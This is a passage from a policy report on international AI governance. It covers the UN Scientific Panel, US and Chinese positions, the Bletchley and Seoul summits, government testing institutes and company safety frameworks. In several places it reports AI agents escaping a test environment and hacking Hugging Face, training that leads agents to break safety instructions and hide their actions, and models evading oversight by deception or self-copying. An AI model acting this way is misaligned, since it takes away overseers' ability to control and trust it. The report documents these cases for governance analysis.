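Few governments would object to any of this in public, and none of it obliges them to do anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), by New York University researcher Joris de Mooij, quotes the Co-Chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those three topics cover nearly everything a negotiation would have to settle. De Mooij's earlier *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), also from the Center, argues that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also pulls its texts towards the lowest common denominator.

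A narrow agreement on child protection looks more likely than one on advanced AI in general. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva, three weeks after the G7 leaders adopted a declaration on protecting minors online.

### The Panel's first reports

The Panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as its Co-Chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the members took up their posts. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

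Some findings are useful to governments that lack their own specialists. Tanner and colleagues cite the Panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lagged. The Panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

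Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) explains that the report describes a dilemma for officials, who need evidence to govern AI well but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until it is conclusive. The Co-Chairs still declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. The resolution did not allow them to prescribe policy in any case.

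Within days, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traced the definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text through the EU's AI Act to the Panel's report, and argued that successive versions had removed mention of the people who build the systems. The OECD's decision to drop the phrase "human-defined" in 2023 partly supports this argument, but the change had a practical purpose, and a definition does not decide who is liable for harm. Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The wording still matters because lawmakers copied the OECD's definition and may copy the Panel's.

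The Panel's most important work so far is a brief on a single incident. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel published its brief on 21 September, and the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about the risk was no reason to assume that people would stay in control.

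Supporters of an AI panel had asked in 2019 for quick reports on unexpected events, and the Panel produced one in about two months. Two days later, Bengio briefed the Security Council at a meeting on AI and international security that France had called. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for international cooperation. This put the Panel's evidence before the one UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. But the meeting was a briefing, and the United States and China, which can each veto a Council decision, disagreed about what should follow.

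### How governments voted and what they want

American policy has changed sharply. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was adopted without a vote. The Trump administration did not force a vote on the August 2025 resolution. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that the administration came out against UN governance of AI the following month, the day before Guterres launched the Dialogue.

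In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee because of his links with a state-owned bank. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

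The objection makes more sense as a precaution than as a description of the Panel's mandate, since the Panel cannot regulate anything. Supporters of an expert panel have argued since 2018 that agreed facts would make treaties easier to reach, so a government that does not want a treaty has reason to oppose the Panel.

The administration has kept to this position. In New Delhi that month, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva in July. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios warned the Security Council against letting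 dialogue drift towards global governance.

The United States does cooperate on AI in groups that it can lead or choose. A senior State Department official said in June that talks with allies about particular security threats were continuing, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). That month, 34 other countries signed an American statement supporting AI-led growth. In September, the United States also reached a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents, as de Mooij notes in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

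The Chinese government supports the UN bodies and wants them to concentrate on capacity-building, which it called a "core issue" for the Panel. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China gives up little by taking this position while the UN has no oversight powers, and it wins favour with developing countries that want access to the technology.

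China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents it as the first of its kind, which overlooks GPAI. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of earlier Chinese proposals.

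The new organisation could become the rival forum that the Carnegie Endowment warned about in 2024. But it has done too little so far for anyone to tell, and governments are not dividing neatly into camps. Kazakhstan signed the Chinese agreement in July, weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI.

**The European Union** has been the most consistent supporter of the UN bodies among the large economies that regulate AI. It welcomed the 2025 resolution, stressed the Panel's scientific independence when the Assembly appointed the members, and warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom. The EU has its own AI law and does not depend on the UN for rules, but it gains from a shared body of evidence that makes its own rules easier to defend abroad. It also joined Pax Silica in June.

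**Developing countries.** The Group of 77 wants practical help and a say in the rules, and its members provided much of the majority for the Panel. Some members also want regulation. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for rules on AI and large technology companies in the September debate. Speakers from 128 delegations mentioned AI in that debate, up from five delegations four years earlier.

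The UN has not yet met the test set for an expert panel, which was that the United States and China accept the same assessment and negotiators use it. China backs the Panel, while the United States disputes that it should exist. The hope in the 2019 academic proposal was that the UN would coordinate the other AI bodies, but no one there does so. The Dialogue gives these bodies a place to share information, and their number keeps growing.

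### Autonomous weapons: the same years, a different forum

Governments have held separate talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, under a 1980 UN convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. These talks are a useful comparison because they had advantages over the AI processes. The subject was narrow, the forum had already produced binding protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers, and the United States, China and Russia all took part.

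In 2019, the year of the OECD AI Principles, the parties to the convention endorsed 11 guiding principles. These state that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. Many governments expected a treaty to follow. But the convention works by consensus, which let a few military powers keep negotiations from starting for years.

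In September 2025, Guterres told the Security Council that he wanted a legally binding ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control, according to a United Nations account of the meeting. Governments missed that deadline. After an expert group worked on a draft text, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to develop international rules, but left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

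Seven years after agreeing on principles, governments still had no treaty, even though their forum was designed to write treaties. Some of the states with the most advanced weapons did not want to give them up or accept limits on their use. A lack of evidence had little to do with the delay, since diplomats had heard from military, legal and technical experts throughout. A scientific panel can help governments that are unsure of the facts, but it can do much less when a powerful state understands them and still prefers no rules.

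## Bletchley: how a new summit arose and what governments agreed

The British government organised the Bletchley summit in about five months, whereas the UN's advisory body on AI took three years to assemble. On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met AI companies at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The governments accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, but committed to little that would prevent it. The summit also produced an understanding on testing and a scientific report that has since gone through several editions, and the British and American governments used the occasion to announce new AI safety institutes.

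### From ChatGPT to the announcement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Unlike earlier systems that recommended videos or mastered a single game, it could attempt a wide range of intellectual tasks, and any politician could try it.

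At first, the British government kept its existing policy. In a white paper in March 2023, ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate the large models behind such chatbots, and that they preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own industries. That month the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, as did the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth.

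In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Sunak later described it as a safety project, but the New Statesman noted that the original press release had put more emphasis on building British AI models for economic growth.

Warnings about AI increased in May. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. According to the official account, reproduced in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, he told them that AI could transform humanity for the better but needed guardrails to win public confidence. Six days later the three executives and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which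 called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Sunak announced the summit in June, on a visit to the White House. On 12 June he told a London technology conference that the three companies had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models. He then put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce and shifted its focus to safety research. Hogarth had argued publicly that people were "not powerless to slow down this race".

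Officials published five objectives for the summit on 4 September. By mid-October they were negotiating the text, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

### Who shaped the agenda

The evidence about who first suggested the summit is thin. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance, but they rely on a news article from the following year. In an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), originally a New York Times article, Sunak recalled the executives saying that AI was advancing at a pace "surprising even to them". In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on the ethical use of AI.

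Sunak appointed two representatives to lead the preparations: Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, and Matt Clifford, who ran an investment firm. According to TIME, Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, had helped design the taskforce that spring, and led the summit negotiations. He explained his reasoning to MPs a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said neither the companies nor the government could tell in advance what those models would be able to do.

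Taskforce researchers also influenced the discussion directly by opening the roundtables with presentations of their early test results. The Americans had some influence too. Clifford's team spoke to the White House and the Commerce Department, at first weekly and then daily. Vice President Kamala Harris's office helped get civil society leaders invited, according to an anonymous source in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

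This evidence suggests that a few advisers around Sunak set the agenda and that company leaders had his attention early. It does not show that the companies dictated the agenda, because by May 2023 Sunak could have encountered the same warnings from Hinton, the open letter or Hogarth.

### Why Britain called a new meeting

Clifford acknowledged that the G7, the OECD, GPAI and the UN were already discussing AI. His main reason for not relying on them was speed. He told the MPs that UN processes "traditionally take a long time", and he expected the next generation of models in the summer of 2024.

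The G7 was already writing its code of conduct for developers under the Hiroshima Process. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose existential risk as the summit's subject to avoid duplicating that work.

None of the existing bodies had the right membership either. China was not a member of the G7, the OECD or GPAI. It was a member of the UN, but the UN had no natural place for companies alongside governments. By hosting its own event, Britain could choose the guests and the topic without other members' approval.

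Status was another reason Britain wanted to host the summit. It had left the European Union and had neither America's AI companies nor the EU's large market. Sunak said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and observers quoted by ITPro Today saw an unpopular prime minister trying to win back influence for Britain and attract investment. These motives are compatible with a sincere concern about safety.

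Britain continued to work through the older bodies. It chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, and the same civil servants worked on both the summit and the G7 process.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day of the summit. All 28 countries and the EU had agreed to it, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

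The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They included some narrow systems with dangerous abilities, which could cover a program for designing proteins, for example. They then accepted several claims about these models:

- People may misuse them deliberately, or may fail to keep them aligned with human intentions.
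- Nobody fully understands what they can do, so their behaviour is hard to predict.
- The risks are especially worrying in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the models may also spread disinformation.
- Their most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".
- The companies that build them have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety.

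This went well beyond the OECD AI Principles, which did not single out the most powerful systems. But the signatories accepted only a "potential" for catastrophe. They gave no estimate of its likelihood and did not mention extinction, so a government that thought the danger remote could honestly sign.

The governments also made few promises. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries, support research and meet again in 2024. They did not agree to pass any law, limit the training of any model or define an unacceptable level of risk. They only encouraged companies to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. Clifford told MPs that the text was a communiqué and created no formal obligations.

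Some participants wanted more. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists ideas that participants left for later summits. One was to presume that models, perhaps only those above a certain level of capability, are dangerous until their developers prove them safe. Others were to let governments test models during training and to require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law.

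They also failed to agree on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Supporters argued that outsiders can inspect these models, and that releasing them prevents a few American companies from controlling the technology. Opponents replied that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after releasing it.

### The decision to invite China

Some members of Sunak's Conservative Party objected to inviting China, and his team did not know whether Beijing would accept. The team invited China anyway because they thought an agreement without it would mean much less. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the decision in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, arguing that excluding China would do nothing to slow its development of AI.

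China sent a delegation, signed the Declaration and agreed to support the scientific report. Clifford presented the Declaration as the first such statement that the United States and China had signed together. This was true of statements on frontier AI, but both countries had accepted the G20's AI principles in 2019. At Bletchley, the two countries with the most advanced AI agreed in writing for the first time that it might cause a catastrophe, at a time when their relations were poor.

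The organisers kept China out of the session on testing models. Clifford told MPs that this had always been the plan and that there had been no quarrel. Testing required governments and companies to share sensitive information, and Britain had no security partnership with China. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none in China. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, pointed out that this could change. In January 2025 a chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had no part in the Bletchley testing arrangement, became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store.

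### Testing models before release

On the second day Sunak chaired a meeting of ten governments, the EU and nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. Seven of the companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The British added Mistral, a French company that favours open models, and Elon Musk's xAI.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the result a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more cautious. In it, governments recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society. They planned to invest in testing and share results where they safely could. The text does not oblige any company to hand over a particular model by a particular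 date. The chair's summary goes further, recording that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Perrigo (2023) noted in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that Sunak did not explain how this differed from the access three of the companies had promised him in June. Officials were still working out what the June promise meant. TIME reported in January 2025 that they first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which allow much deeper inspection than using a model through a chat window. The companies refused to share the weights, their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request.

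The two sides then agreed that government researchers would test models running on the companies' computers and that the companies would keep no logs of the questions. Otherwise a company might learn what the tests were and train a model to pass them. The researchers would not enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, explained that they could instead ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

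The companies' record since then is mixed. In February 2024 people close to them complained that the tests were slow and pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product, according to a Financial Times story relayed by China Daily. Hogarth replied that the companies had agreed to testing before release and that his institute was carrying it out. In May Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee voiced concern about suggestions that some developers had withheld their models. Its report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, asked the next government to name any that had refused. Computer Weekly noted that the concern rested on reporting by Politico. The committee itself named no company.

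The British AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave a more positive account that spring, reporting "real engagement" from the leading companies and saying it had tested one frontier model before release. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, but it also tested models that were already public, so this total is weak evidence of how well companies kept their promise. By January 2025, TIME had named three models that the institute tested before release: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

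Google was less forthcoming with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025. According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, TIME found that the institute had not received the model before its release. A Google spokesperson said the company had shared the model with the institute, which is consistent with TIME's finding if Google shared it after the release.

Cooperation has since improved. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently reached agreements with the institute and shared models before deployment. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings within six days of the announcement.

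The understanding therefore changed what several of the most important developers do, though there is much less public evidence about the other companies at the meeting. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks, so the institute's tests can find dangers but cannot certify that a model is safe. If the institute finds a danger, the company, not the government, decides what to do about it.

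### The British and American institutes

Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, in a speech the week before the summit, and launched it at Bletchley. It was the taskforce under a new name, with a permanent role and a promise to continue its funding of £100 million to the end of the decade. Its job was to test advanced models, study their risks and reduce the chance that rapid progress would surprise the government.

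Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible, gave the MPs two reasons for doing the testing inside government. He said that companies in a hurry to sell a product should not be the only judges of its safety, and that the science of testing was so new that it needed public money. Clifford added that private companies lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for the worst dangers.

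In London on 1 November, Harris announced an American institute that would sit in the Commerce Department and write guidelines for evaluating models. It would also advise regulators on matters such as discrimination by algorithms and labels for AI-generated content. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share their safety tests. These requirements were legally binding on American companies, unlike anything agreed at Bletchley. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

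British newspapers complained that the Americans had upstaged Sunak. Martin thought the summit had instead given Washington a deadline. The timing supports his view, since Harris announced an American AI safety institute on the summit's first day. But American officials had been working on AI safety for months and might have created the institute anyway.

Britain invested much more in its institute than the United States did. The Star reported in May 2026 that the British institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart would receive about $10 million that year. The British researchers had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they tested, but they had no regulatory power, and companies did not tell them how they trained their models. Both institutes have since changed their names.

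### The International AI Safety Report

A week before the summit, Sunak proposed a scientific report on frontier AI and said that the IPCC had inspired it. The governments at Bletchley agreed to support the project, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records, and Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead it. The project revived part of what Canada and France had wanted from their International Panel on AI in 2018.

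Bengio and a group of independent researchers summarise published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the available safeguards work. They do no new experiments and recommend no policies. Participating governments and international organisations nominate the members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, and a small secretariat in the British government manages the work. Because the researchers have the final say over the content, they can finish much faster than the IPCC, but no government has to accept what they write.

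| Edition | Published | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts; ready for the Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts; ready for the Paris summit |
| Two short updates | October and November 2025 | New capabilities, then technical safeguards |
| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 experts; ready for the New Delhi summit |

Bell had asked Clifford whether such a report would be out of date as soon as it appeared. That nearly happened with the first full report, published in 2025. The writers finished it in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note about o3 before publication. The short updates in autumn 2025 were a response to the same problem.

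California has made the clearest government use of the report. In June 2025, experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on frontier AI drew on it to describe the risks. Their advice influenced a state law, passed that September, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The report has also influenced the United Nations. The 2025 edition described the "evidence dilemma" that the UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, presented to officials in 2026.

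The plans of 2018 and 2019 called for an expert panel whose work would lead to an international agreement. The report has not yet led to one. The United States and China both nominated experts for the early editions, so for a time the project was closer to an assessment shared by the two countries than GPAI had ever been. But the American government did not back the 2026 edition.

### The critics and their answers

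About 150 people attended the summit. Some of them, and many people who did not attend, thought the guest list was too narrow. Vidushi Marda, an Indian researcher from the nonprofit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society delegates came from the United States and Britain. She told Perrigo that the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, saw "complete industry capture" and feared rules that would protect the leading companies.

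Mian replied that officials had consulted more widely beforehand, through events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and others, and had published the list of organisations that attended. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of imbalance, because company executives sat with heads of government to discuss testing, and the British government depended on the companies' goodwill for access to models. Sunak did not help his case by ending the summit with an on-stage interview of Musk, which Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, found "oddly deferential".

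Other critics objected to the summit's focus on possible future catastrophes. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said that AI was "already causing problems in the present". Martin, who supported the summit, made the most careful version of this argument. Attention is limited, so focusing too much on an unlikely catastrophe leaves less for everyday problems. Governments had once worried about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, he wrote, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day.

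Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also denied that the summit had ignored present harms. In one session, researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. Kak herself thought the organisers had widened the programme late in the process, and she welcomed the change. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has strengthened Clifford's case by making it harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical, although that incident was very far from the extinction that some of the 2023 warnings described.

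The people who complained about the lack of binding rules took the danger seriously. Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". Peter Kyle, the Labour Party's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man". Sunak answered that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and needed to build expertise first.

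That was a reasonable argument for delay. In February 2024 Sunak's government wrote that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models. Labour promised such rules before it won the election that July, but has not passed them. Sunak has since moved away from mandatory rules. In November 2025 he told Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were cooperating well with the institute's voluntary tests (*ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, 2025).

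## Seoul: company safety commitments and the network of safety institutes

At Bletchley, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models, but nobody settled what should happen if a test found something dangerous. Britain and South Korea returned to that question when they hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to decide in advance how much risk they would accept and to hold back any model that exceeded the limit. Governments said they would work on limits of their own and connect their AI safety institutes.

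### What the governments signed

Leaders agreed on two texts on the first day of the summit, and ministers agreed on another the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains all three.

| Text | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity are linked goals |
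| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same leaders | Cooperation on the science of AI safety, with an international network as an ambition |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia | Descriptions of severe risks and a plan to define thresholds for them |

China signed none of the three. The leaders' group was the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea, so its texts were agreements among friendly governments. China's absence from the Ministerial Statement, which the law firm Freshfields pointed out at the time, was a bigger loss. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, but was now outside the group that intended to define when AI risks became severe. Brazil had also signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul.

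The leaders put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety. They also linked the summits to older bodies by welcoming the newly revised OECD AI Principles, supporting the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, and promising to work through the UN, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and GPAI.

The ministers' statement was more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. It described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.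 Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted that the statement lacked specificity.

### What the companies promised

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments came from more places than the leaders did. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in Abu Dhabi. MLex (2025) reported that in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the British government added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

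The companies agreed to eight clauses, which apply only to their most capable general-purpose models. They promised to:

1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the results of outside evaluations, again as appropriate.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose the thresholds, and monitor how close each model comes.
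3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They will continue only if they judge that the remaining risk is below it. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep improving their ability to do all this, and take account of new standards and research.
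6. Give named people the responsibility and resources to carry out the commitments.
7. Tell the public how they are doing so, unless this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.
8. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's conduct, if they take part at all.

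Each company also promised to publish a safety framework applying these clauses to its own models by the French summit. A separate list of current good practices, such as hiring outsiders to attack a model and labelling AI-generated pictures, closely follows what several of the companies promised the White House in 2023.

The main idea came from the companies and from researchers close to them. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, after working on it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also released theirs before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and philanthropist, called such promises "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections must be in place. He argued that people could agree on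 these without agreeing on how soon the danger would arrive, and that voluntary policies could serve as prototypes for regulation.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a case in which such a policy took effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's capability thresholds. It therefore strengthened the security around the model's weights and made the model harder to trick into ignoring its rules. Anthropic had written its original policy before the Seoul summit, so the summit deserves little credit, but the case shows that a threshold can change how a company releases a product.

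The wording also gives companies a lot of discretion. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments may offer advice but have no veto. The companies also inserted a sentence before the eight clauses stating that their approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they explain the changes in public. The sentence refers to all eight clauses, so a company could arguably abandon any of them, including the promise to hold back a dangerous model, and still comply with the text.

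The British government was not seeking mandatory rules. A reporter asked when it would push for them, and the technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had done so by March 2025, a month after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR named the same 12 in December 2025.

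That left eight of the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count all eight as having broken their promise and note that they include every Chinese signatory. METR's December 2025 list appears to be the latest that covers all 20, so some of the eight may have published policies since.

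The lack of a framework matters more at MiniMax and Zhipu than at Inflection, because they release capable open models, which they cannot withdraw once released. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before Seoul, and Inflection was no longer competing to build the most advanced models.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed similar safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities with the Seoul text, including the companies' promises to search for severe threats by attacking their own models and to be open about what the models can do. It hoped this might bring companies around the world closer together. But its list of similarities did not include thresholds or a promise to hold back a model that crosses one. Practice has also lagged behind the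 promises. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a more demanding Chinese framework, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line could lead a company to restrict a model's release or further development. The framework is a template that companies are not required to adopt.

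The published frameworks vary in quality. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison by Oxford researchers, who found that companies increasingly used the same overall structure but differed in their terms and in how specific they were. Most also ignored the research on risk management that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used for decades. METR's page points to an article from the Federation of American Scientists with a more basic complaint, that the thresholds were too vague and the safeguards not cautious enough. Vague thresholds make the arrangement hard to enforce, because a company that never defined "meaningful help" with a weapon can always say that its model didn't provide it.

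Even a precise threshold works only if someone is willing to apply it. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, argued that pausing a model costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Schuett wanted each company to have internal auditors to check whether it follows its own policy. Others have proposed reviews by outside firms, but the Seoul text requires neither these reviews nor internal auditors.

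### Alleged breaches and a dropped promise

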